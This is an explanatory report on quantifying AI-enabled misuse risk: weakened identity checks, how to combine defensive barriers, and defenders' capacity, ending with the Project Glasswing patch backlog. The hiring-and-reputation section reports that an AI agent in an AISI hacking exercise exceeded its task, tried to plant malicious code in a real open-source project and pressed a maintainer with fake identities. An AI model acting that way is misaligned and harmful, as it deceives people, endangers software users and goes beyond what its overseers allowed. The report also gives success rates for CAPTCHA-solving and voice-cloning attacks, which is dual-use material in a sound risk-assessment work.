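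Automatic updates also don't help products that no longer receive fixes, and they are poorly suited to industrial equipment. A faulty update can stop many machines at once, as one from CrowdStrike did in 2024.

Owners can isolate such machines on the network, limiting who can connect to them and what they can connect to. If owners isolated 8,000 of the 10,000 machines in the tail, an exploit on day 180 could reach 13,000 machines instead of 21,000. But restricting access to trusted networks only reduces exposure to the internet and does not stop an attacker who is already inside, Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security said in SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns*. VMware's maker, Broadcom, fixed that serious flaw in its vCenter management software on 29 July 2026. Attackers were using it by 3 August, and ransomware groups had joined them by mid-September.

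With a seven-day half-life and an isolated tail, about 84,000 machines are still open to attack on day 1 and about 7,000 on day 30. To protect against attackers who strike on day 1, owners have to use measures they can apply before they have tested the fix, such as switching off the affected feature or blocking access to it. In 2021, for example, a flaw in the logging software Log4j left a vast number of systems exposed, but filtering outgoing traffic blocked every public exploit for it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The SC Media commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* therefore recommends recording machines as "unpatched and mitigated" when such a measure is in place.

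An assessor who gives credit for isolation has to check whether the patching data already count isolated machines as fixed. Moody's counts a flaw as closed once outside scans no longer detect it, so an unpatched machine taken off the public internet looks the same as a patched one. A separate reduction for isolation would then count the same protection twice.

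## Which existing identity checks does AI weaken?

AI weakens identity checks that have worked because imitating someone was hard. A bank that recognises customers by their voices depends on few criminals being able to imitate a stranger, whereas a software fix closes a flaw to every attacker, however good their tools. Once software makes imitation easy, the voice check can fail even though the bank has changed nothing, so its past record is weaker evidence that it still works.

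An AI system that can imitate people may weaken a barrier as well as raise technical success. In the worked example, if the barrier is an identity check and AI cuts its strength from 90% to 50%, ten attacks a year succeed with AI instead of two, and the capability threshold falls from 5% to 1%.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures of buses, that a website sets to tell people from programs. It does not check who the person is. Websites use CAPTCHAs mainly to stop programs from opening fake accounts or trying stolen passwords in bulk.

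Programs could solve many CAPTCHAs before general AI models could. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), 1,400 people attempted 14,000 puzzles of the kinds found on popular websites. They got 50% to 85% right, depending on the type, while programs described in earlier papers scored 85% to 100%. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, recommended retiring version 2 of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA.

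Researchers had usually built each of those programs for one type of puzzle. General models can attempt many types, though their early results were modest. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of modern puzzles and every AI agent did far worse. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that general models succeeded on 42.3% of first attempts on average. Puzzles that stop most first attempts are still a weak barrier if a website allows retries, because an agent with a 40% chance on each independent attempt has a 78% chance of passing within three.

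*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. By June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on plain pages and 62% on harder versions. For eight of the types, the test could also check how an agent moved and clicked. Adding this check lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success on those types from 88% to 24%, and the best score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pages were simulations without the full bot detection of a live website, so these scores don't translate directly into attackers' success rates.

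*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial defences in more realistic conditions, on the researchers' own public websites. Seven paid solving services passed the puzzle-based checks every time. They passed only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle and scores signals such as the visitor's browser, account and behaviour. Criminals could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs long before they could pay for AI, and some solving services use human workers as well as software, so the perfect score can't be attributed to AI alone.

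A CAPTCHA adds a cost to each attempt even when anyone can pay to have it solved. Solving services charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand. If an attacker earns $2 from every thousand stolen passwords he tries, paying $3 per thousand CAPTCHAs makes the campaign unprofitable, but at 10 cents he keeps $1.90. How well a CAPTCHA protects against low-value mass abuse therefore depends on the price of solving it. It gives no protection against someone who needs a single account to order DNA, since he can solve it himself.

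Defenders can make CAPTCHAs harder for machines, but much of the burden falls on legitimate users. The most resistant audio design in *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026) took its 50 human testers a median of 81.7 seconds. In experiments by Searles and colleagues, 18% to 45% of participants gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA.

### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks identify callers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint. Suppliers usually report the accuracy of these systems as a false match rate, which is the share of impostors accepted when they make no effort to sound like the customer.

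Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a voice recognition model to accept only one impostor in 10,000. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The model accepted 43% of the clones from one program, 56% from another and 83% from the third. A detector of synthetic speech had an error rate of 0.83% on speech from the programs it was trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight unfamiliar programs.

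Hong and colleagues trained the recognition model themselves, and a bank may also check other things, such as the caller's number. Their figures measure how one component performs under attack, not the share of fraudulent calls that succeed. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that independent auditors used synthetic speech to get past voice checks that banks had deployed, but this doesn't establish how often such checks fail.

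The evidence is strong enough to assume that a voice check alone offers no protection against an attacker who can clone voices. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for US government services, already bar the use of voice comparison to log in.

People recognise voices too, and many businesses rely on this when they approve payments. In Switzerland, criminals cloned the voice of an entrepreneur's business partner and, in calls over two weeks, persuaded him to send several million francs to an account in Asia, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. Better voice software at his bank might not have helped, because he ordered the transfers himself.

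### Remote document and face checks

Online services often ask new customers for a photo of an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then checks whether the document looks genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether a live person is in front of the camera.

NIST requires face recognition to have a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000. For tests in which an impostor presents an imitation of the customer's face, it recommends an acceptance rate below 7%, a limit 700 times as high. An assessor who assumes a face check stops 99.99% of impostors is using the rate for people who aren't trying to deceive the check. Both figures are also targets for products and don't show how well products perform against the latest AI.

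Much of the other evidence is expert opinion and rule changes. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Fraudcast* (2026) calls traditional identity verification increasingly unreliable. It draws on two papers that more than 130 experts helped to write, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. iProov (2025), a vendor of face checks, explains that NIST now expects services that check new customers remotely, without a live agent, to look for signs of AI-generated images. This evidence shows that specialists take the threat seriously, but not how often identity checks fail.

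Official figures show how common suspected identity fraud is, but not how much of it involves AI. In 2021, 42% of the suspicious activity reports that American financial firms filed involved compromised identity or login checks, according to Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026). In 2023, identity-related cases made up almost three quarters of banks' reports and about half of their value, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Brings Challenges and Opportunities for Digital Identity in Financial Services*. These figures can't be used to calculate growth, because the first covers all firms that must report and the second covers only banks. Both also count suspected cases rather than confirmed losses. The 2021 figure predates today's image and video generators, which suggests that remote checks deserved only moderate trust even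 then. For a current estimate, an assessor needs results from tests with AI-made documents and faces, and should use a wide range until those results are available.

### Hiring and reputation checks

Employers judge applicants by interviews, references and past work. They also assume that someone who lied about their skills would soon fail at the job. AI makes that assumption less reliable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that North Korean operatives with little coding ability were using AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

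Such schemes also worked before AI was much help. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. The US Justice Department said the scheme had deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million between 2020 and 2023. So although Anthropic's finding is good evidence that AI can replace a missing skill, it is much weaker evidence that AI has increased the number of impostors hired. Neither case includes the number of impostors employers turned away, which is needed to calculate how often identity checks fail.

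Open-source software projects rely on reputation in a similar way. Volunteers called maintainers decide whose changes to accept, and a contributor's history or the support of other users can influence them. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in March 2024, someone using an invented name spent more than two years winning a maintainer's trust, while other accounts pressed him to share control. Such attacks were rare because they took so much work.

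In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar within four days. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the case. AISI had given agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Although it had not been told to deceive anyone, it created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions of various kinds in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and no evidence of resulting harm.

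AISI warns that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. Some task instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, and AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent took the whole situation for a fictional test. The incident shows that a model can combine fake identities with social pressure in the real world, but it gives little evidence of how often this would work, because a single refusal is compatible, at 95% confidence, with maintainers who approve up to 95% of such requests. According to AISI, human vigilance narrowly stopped the agent in several cases, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable one.

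### One identity check behind several barriers

Threat models often list barriers separately even when they depend on the same proof of identity. A DNA supplier that receives an order for a dangerous sequence has to decide whether the customer is a genuine researcher. An AI developer with a vetted-access programme has to make almost the same decision before giving someone its strongest biology or hacking functions. Account bans also depend on identity, because a banned user who can obtain a new identity can come back.

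Suppose convincing false identities cut follow-up in the earlier screening example from 80% to 50%. Screening then stops only 30% of attempts instead of 49%, even though the software recognises dangerous sequences as well as before. If the same identities also cut the share of malicious applicants refused by a vetted-access programme from 90% to 60%, four times as many get through. An assessor who corrects only the screening estimate will overestimate how many malicious applicants the access programme refuses. How far the two losses compound depends on whether the same attackers get past both checks.

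Not all identity checks rely on evidence that AI can fabricate. Some suppliers accept a scanned document and a video, which AI can fake. Others call the biosafety office at the customer's university on a number they already have, and rely on the office to know its own researchers. An assessor therefore needs to know what evidence each check uses, not just that a programme "verifies customers".

### What could replace the weakened checks?

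Passkeys replace a person's knowledge, appearance or voice with a secret key held on their device. The website stores a matching public key and sends a new challenge at each login. The user unlocks the device, which then signs the challenge. The device ties each key to one website's address, so a fake website can't collect a usable signature. NIST calls this phishing resistance because it doesn't rely on the user noticing a fraud. Codes that users type by hand don't qualify. The privacy risk is also low when fingerprint or face data only unlocks the device and never leaves it.

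A passkey proves only that the same device has returned, not who the customer was when he signed up, so it does little for a DNA supplier with a new buyer. Account recovery is another gap, because a bank that lets a customer replace a lost passkey by answering questions over the phone has brought back the weaker check. A hardware-bound credential prevents copying because its key cannot leave a particular chip or token, but it makes recovery more frequent. ISACA's *Future-Proof Access* identifies lost or forgotten keys as the most common difficulty in adoption. An organisation that uses hardware tokens also has to buy and distribute them.

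Call-backs need no new technology. An employee who receives a payment request by phone hangs up and calls a number already on file. This could have exposed the Swiss fraud if the real business partner had answered. Call-backs mainly take staff time. If a company makes 10,000 payments a year and checks the largest 2% with ten-minute calls, the calls take about 33 hours. They work only for people whose trusted contact details the company already has, and they fail when employees skip them for a supposedly urgent request.

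Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to show that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. They could replace CAPTCHAs and make it harder to create fake accounts in large numbers. They can't show that the person is honest or qualified, and a real person can lend or sell the credential. To stop people from enrolling twice, some schemes collect biometric data, which is hard to replace after a leak. World, a project that scans irises, has met resistance for this reason, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in the country in March 2024. A scheme based on government documents avoids the scan but excludes people without papers and still needs a reliable document check at enrolment.

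### How long should the credit last?

A test of an identity check measures its strength against the imitation tools of that date. The results for synthetic-speech detectors show how quickly such a measurement can become outdated. Let *u* be the share of attacks that use voice programs the detector didn't train on, and treat the two error rates that Hong and colleagues measured as the shares of fakes it accepts. Then

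fakes accepted = 0.83% + 24.01% × *u*

Suppose that *u* starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a month as criminals adopt new programs. The detector would then accept 8% of fakes after three months and 15% after six. If the assessor assumed that it would accept no more than 5%, the bank would have to retrain and retest it in less than two months. The monthly rise is invented, and the test with unfamiliar programs used only 326 recordings, so the exact interval is uncertain. But Hong and colleagues note that new kinds of voice program appear monthly, while retraining detectors takes months or years.

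NIST classes login codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted". An organisation may use them only if it accepts that the risk will probably grow, offers an alternative and plans for when they are no longer acceptable. An assessor can likewise treat the credit given to an identity check as temporary, recording the test date, the imitation tools used and the barriers that depend on the check. The record should also state the lower credit figure that applies once the test is out of date. A much better generator, a sharp fall in the price of imitation or a successful fraud should prompt a retest before the scheduled date.

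Outside certification can help but may lag behind attackers. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, released criteria in July 2026 that cover fake biometric data inserted into a system, almost a year after NIST updated its guidelines. In the example, a detector that the bank retrained and retested only once a year would exceed the 5% limit for about ten months each year.

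## Can the effects of several barriers be multiplied together?

If the same false identity satisfies both a DNA supplier and an AI developer, an attacker gets past two barriers for the effort of one. An assessor who simply multiplied the two pass rates would overstate the protection. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability describes the attackers who have already passed all the earlier barriers. For four barriers, the rule is

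P(pass all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Here P(1) is the probability of passing the first barrier, and P(3 | 1, 2) is the probability of passing the third for someone who has passed the first two. Multiplying the overall pass rates instead works only if the barriers are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. If four independent barriers each stop 90% of attackers, 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, get through.

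### What happens when attackers differ in skill

Suppose that 5% of attackers are skilled and pass each barrier with probability 0.6, while the rest pass with probability 0.0737. Each barrier still stops 90% of attackers overall, because 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.0737 = 0.1. The share who pass all four is

0.05 × 0.6⁴ + 0.95 × 0.0737⁴ = 0.0065

That is about 65 in 10,000, or 65 times the first answer. For any one attacker in this example, the results at the barriers are independent. The dependence arises only because attackers differ in skill. Each barrier stops mostly unskilled people, so the group that reaches the next one is more skilled on average.

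| Barrier | Attackers who reach it | Share who are skilled | Share it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 5% | 90% |
| Second | 1,000 | 30% | 77% |
| Third | 232 | 78% | 52% |
| Fourth | 112 | 97% | 42% |

The fourth barrier is as strong as the first but faces much better attackers. The later barriers are still worth having, since 65 attackers get through all four, compared with 1,000 if there were only one.

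Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a general formula for two systems that look for intruders. If the systems miss shares *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

*Q*₁ × *Q*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when attacks that tend to get past one system also tend to get past the other. For the first two barriers in the table, the product is 0.01 and the covariance that corrects it is larger, at 0.013. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with software the covariance was much larger than the product.

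The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of attackers are good at forging documents and half at disguising DNA sequences. If a customer check misses 18% of the forgers and 2% of the others, and a sequence check misses 2% of the forgers and 18% of the others, each misses 10% overall. Together they miss 36 attackers in 10,000, compared with 100 if their errors were independent. Defenders can aim for this by choosing a second barrier that catches the attackers the first is most likely to miss.

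### Other sources of dependence

One AI system may help an attacker at every step. If it doubles his chance of passing each of four independent barriers, from 10% to 20%, his chance of passing all four rises sixteenfold. If only half of attackers use it, 8.5 in 10,000 of all attackers get through, but an assessor who first averaged the two groups' pass rates to 15% would predict only about 5 in 10,000. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reduces this error by having experts estimate the steps for a stated level of AI ability. It also notes that an intruder who has found a way to move through a network may reuse it, which makes later moves easier.

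Barriers can share a supplier, software or data. If two DNA suppliers check orders against the same database, both will miss any sequence that the database lacks. How much this matters depends on the threat, as Littlewood and Strigini show with the thirteen root servers of the internet's address system. Fires or floods at sites around the world would be close to independent. An attacker who had to guess a different password for each server would need about thirteen times the effort, but if he found a flaw that gave him access to all of them, the extra servers would barely slow him down.

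Defenders who rely on AI may share weaknesses even if they buy from different companies. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. They combined the programs by majority vote, which corrects an error unless most of the programs make it. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures among 48 AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

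Some of this overlap may arise because certain tests are harder than others, which has the same effect as mixing skilled and unskilled attackers. Nogueira and colleagues analysed unusual inputs separately to limit that effect. Both experiments concern accidental errors, so they don't measure how often two AI-based defences would miss the same attack. An attacker could do more damage than the overlap suggests by searching for an input that defeats both defences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the concern to software that similar AI models write, defend and test, since the models may overlook the same defect at all three stages.

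### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several barriers at once. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post, gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that depend on one power supply. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guidance on modelling them to an American reactor safety study of 1975 in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

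The simplest method uses a beta factor, written β, which is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that defeats all the barriers together. If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *q*, then

P(all fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With barriers that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives:

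| β | Attackers per 10,000 who pass four barriers | Attackers per 10,000 who pass ten barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When barriers can fail from a common cause, adding more of them soon stops helping. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with several that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques were independent, they would all fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If 10% of each technique's failures came from a common cause (β = 10%), all ten would fail at once about 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique.

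A β of about 6.4% reproduces the 65 in 10,000 from the example of mixed skills, but the two models give different results when a fifth barrier is added. With the beta factor, 64 attackers would still get through. In the skill example, the number falls to 39, because even skilled attackers fail at each barrier 40% of the time. The beta factor is therefore better suited to a cause that defeats every barrier outright, such as a gap in a shared database, than to differences in skill.

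Nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed methods. Ma writes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US nuclear regulator, and analysts use it to update their estimates. Someone assessing AI misuse will usually have to choose β by judgement, so it makes sense to publish results for several values.

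### Cox's criticism of the product formula

Dependence also affects the risk equation as a whole. American agencies have used a version of it to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the resulting harm (consequence). He also argued that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents can mislead, because the opponents adapt to what they learn.

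*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that leaving out these correlations can reverse the ranking of risks. In an invented example, two companies each face ten attacks a year. Attacks on the first always have a 40% chance of success. Attacks on the second have a 10% chance for half of the year and a 50% chance for the other half, when it is short of staff. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average chance of success gives four successful attacks on the first company and three on the second. But if attackers strike the second company only when it is short of staff, five attacks succeed, which puts it at greater risk than the first.

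An attacker may also investigate his options before choosing. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B will work, he switches to A whenever B won't, which raises his overall chance of success to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%.

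This also changes the best defence. In the example, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker could learn little in advance, concentrating on B would be the better choice. The right choice therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which the product formula does not include.

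Cox instead proposes a two-level model in which the defender works out an attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence. Brown and Cox recommend using a range of attack probabilities when the defender doesn't know what attackers may learn. Both approaches need assumptions about attackers' goals and information, which can be as hard to estimate as the original probabilities.

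The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking down risk. This finding is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because the review describes risk as a function of the three factors, which need not be a simple product. An assessor of AI misuse can keep the factors separate in the risk equation but should treat attempts as depending on the attacker's expected chance of success.

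### Long chains, retries and alarms

A product can also come out too low when the barriers are independent, because small errors in the same direction compound quickly over a long chain. If an assessor gives an attacker an 80% chance at each of ten steps, the product is only 11%, even though 80% may seem like a worst-case assumption. If the true chance at each step is 90%, the product should be 35%.

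Multiplying the chances of passing every step understates the attacker's chance of success if some steps can be skipped. The SaferAI modellers include a step only if failing it would clearly end the attack. When either of two techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, they combine the chances as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Two techniques with a 50% chance each then give a 75% chance of success, whereas treating both as required would give 25%. The modellers also sometimes set the chance of evading defences to 100% because their estimates for other steps already account for evasion.

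A chain of single attempts leaves out retries. If an attacker has probability *p* of success on each of *n* independent tries, his chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone with a 10% chance of passing a barrier on each try has a 27% chance of passing it within three tries. If he gets three tries at each of four independent barriers, his chance of passing all of them rises from 1 in 10,000 to 54 in 10,000. This calculation overstates the benefit of retries for someone who lacks a necessary skill, because he will keep failing for the same reason.

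It can also understate the benefit. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) considers an attacker who searches for an encryption key without trying the same one twice. If there are 100 possible keys, 100 tries guarantee success, but 100 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed only 63% of the time.

Adding a component can give the attacker another way in. Gashi and colleagues studied a motor whose controller uses three encrypted channels and follows the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to send it false commands, but only one to read its confidential data. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each channel, using three channels instead of one lowers the chance of false commands from 10% to 2.8% but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 27%. Whether the extra channels count as protection depends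 on which harm the threat model covers.

Barriers can also reinforce each other, in which case treating them as independent overstates the risk. Suppose a DNA supplier stops 90% of malicious buyers, and those it refuses try a second supplier that is equally strict. If the two suppliers act separately, 19% of the buyers succeed. If the first supplier warns the second about each refusal, and the warning cuts a buyer's chance of success there from 10% to 2%, the total falls to 11.8%. An assessor can count this benefit only if the warning arrives in time and the second supplier can recognise the buyer.

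### Estimating barriers together

Assessors can avoid many of these errors by asking experts what share of the attackers who passed the first three barriers the fourth would stop, rather than what share of all attackers it would stop. The SaferAI modellers asked experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded, which gives the right product if the experts remember that an attacker must have passed every earlier step too. In the example of mixed skills, experts who considered only the previous barrier would put the second, third and fourth pass rates at 23% each. They would then predict that 12 attackers in 10,000 get through, when the correct number is 65.

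Experts can also avoid multiplying by estimating several barriers as a package, as the forecasters did for DNA screening and model safeguards.

When nobody knows how dependent the barriers are, an assessor can calculate the result for full independence and for full dependence. Under full dependence, the weaker barriers add nothing, so the overall pass rate equals that of the strongest barrier. The table uses the earlier worked example, with 200 attempts a year, an AI system that raises technical success to 10%, and a tolerance of one successful attack a year. The example now has two barriers that each stop 90%.

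| Assumption | Share who pass both | Successful attacks a year with AI | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 1% | 0.2 | 50% |
| Mixed skills, as above | 2.3% | 0.5 | 22% |
| Full dependence | 10% | 2 | 5% |

The tolerance falls inside this range, so whether the AI system is judged too dangerous depends on the assumption about dependence. The middle row may still understate the risk, because people who succeed at the technical steps are probably more skilled than the average attacker. The risk can also be lower than independence implies if the barriers reinforce each other or have complementary strengths.

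Information about different kinds of attacker can narrow the range. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for each kind, the share who pass both barriers cannot exceed the lower of the two pass rates. In the example of forgers and people who disguise sequences, that lower rate is 2% for each group, so at most 2% of all attackers could pass both checks. The overall pass rates alone would allow up to 10%.

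Testing the barriers together measures the dependence directly. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 100 pass the first barrier. If the barriers are independent, ten of those should also pass the second, compared with 23 with the mixture of skills. The testers need to vary in ability as real attackers do. If all of them had the skilled group's 60% pass rate, 600 attempts would pass the first barrier and 360 would pass both, as expected under independence, so the results would not show the dependence caused by mixed skills.

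## What happens when attacks or reports exceed defenders' capacity?

A test of several barriers shows how well they work only at the volume tested. Staff who check orders or investigate alarms may have time for all of 1,000 test attempts spread over a year. If 1,000 real attempts arrive in a week, many may succeed because nobody looks at them in time. Saturation occurs when work reaches defenders faster than they can handle it. AI can cause it by producing more attacks, false alarms or reports of flaws to repair.

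### How a queue grows

The simplest model of a queue has one team that takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If the team can handle *μ* cases a day on average and *λ* arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in days, is

average time = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

The formula holds only while *λ* is smaller than *μ*. For a team that can handle ten cases a day, it gives these results:

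| Cases arriving a day | Average time to completion | Share completed within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 99% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 86% |
| 9 | 1 day | 63% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 39% |
| 12 | grows without limit | falls towards zero |

Delays grow well before a team reaches its limit, because staff can't save the idle hours of a quiet day for a busy one. If a team can handle 10 cases a day and receives 12, its backlog grows by two a day. After a month, 60 cases are waiting, and a new one waits about six days.

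Suppose every case is a real attack, and each attack succeeds unless someone deals with it within a day. At eight attacks a day, 1.1 succeed on average. At 9.5 a day, 5.8 succeed, so a 19% rise in attacks produces more than five times as many successes. An assessor who measured the defence at the lower volume and assumed it would still stop 86% of attacks would have predicted only 1.3 successes a day.

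The staff who examine real attacks also have to examine false alarms, so a more sensitive detector can weaken a defence. Suppose 2.5 attacks happen each day and the team can examine ten cases a day. A detector that flags 80% of the attacks and six harmless events produces eight cases, and the team can examine them all. A more sensitive detector flags 90% of the attacks but also 9.75 harmless events, which makes 12 cases. If staff can't tell which cases are real before examining them, and drop the two they can't reach, they catch an average of only 75% of the attacks, compared with 80% using the less sensitive detector.

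Saturation can also lower a capability threshold. In the worked example at the start, a barrier that stops 90% of capable attempts puts the threshold at a technical success rate of 5%. If staff are so busy with false alarms that they can examine only half of the cases, the barrier stops 45% and the threshold falls to 0.9%, which attackers already exceed without AI.

### From candidate flaws to patches

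Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public record of such a backlog. The company launched it in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
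|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Known to have a patch | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages don't form a single sequence. But the totals show two backlogs. Anthropic and its six partner firms have not checked most of the candidates, and maintainers have not released fixes for most of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

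The second backlog has grown since spring. In late May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws in Tuskira's count, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By November the share fixed had risen from about 6% to 12.4%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had also risen, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, the totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day. Fewer than 4,458 flaws probably still need a patch, since some reports don't require one and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

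In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how quickly anyone could find them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. It gave an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. Like Qualys's median patching time, this average excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

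### Two counts of the same repairs

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, who has followed Glasswing since its launch, also took his figure from Anthropic's 2 November data, but from a different part of it.

Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint that hides the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. The window normally closes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The dashboard total may therefore include patches that the ledger does not yet show.

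The glossary doesn't give the 45-day wait as the reason for the gap between the dashboard and the ledger, and the wait can't account for all of it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger on 8 September. The 45 days had passed by 23 October, but the ledger still showed only 217 patches on 2 November. Exceptions to the disclosure policy or slow updates may explain the rest.

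The ledger is therefore a poor guide to how quickly flaws are fixed. It gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208. The dashboard's count of 629 is the better estimate of patches released, but outsiders can't check all of them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

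Press reports added some errors. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings, but 217 of 37,966 is 0.57%. It also describes 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. They are 92% of those entries and almost 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

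The choice of denominator matters much more. The 629 patches are 12.4% of the flaws Anthropic reported but only 1.7% of the candidates, most of which no maintainer has received. The lower percentage reflects both Anthropic's limited capacity to check findings and maintainers' limited capacity to repair them.

### The burden on maintainers

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It reduces Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to maintainers, who also have to write the fixes.

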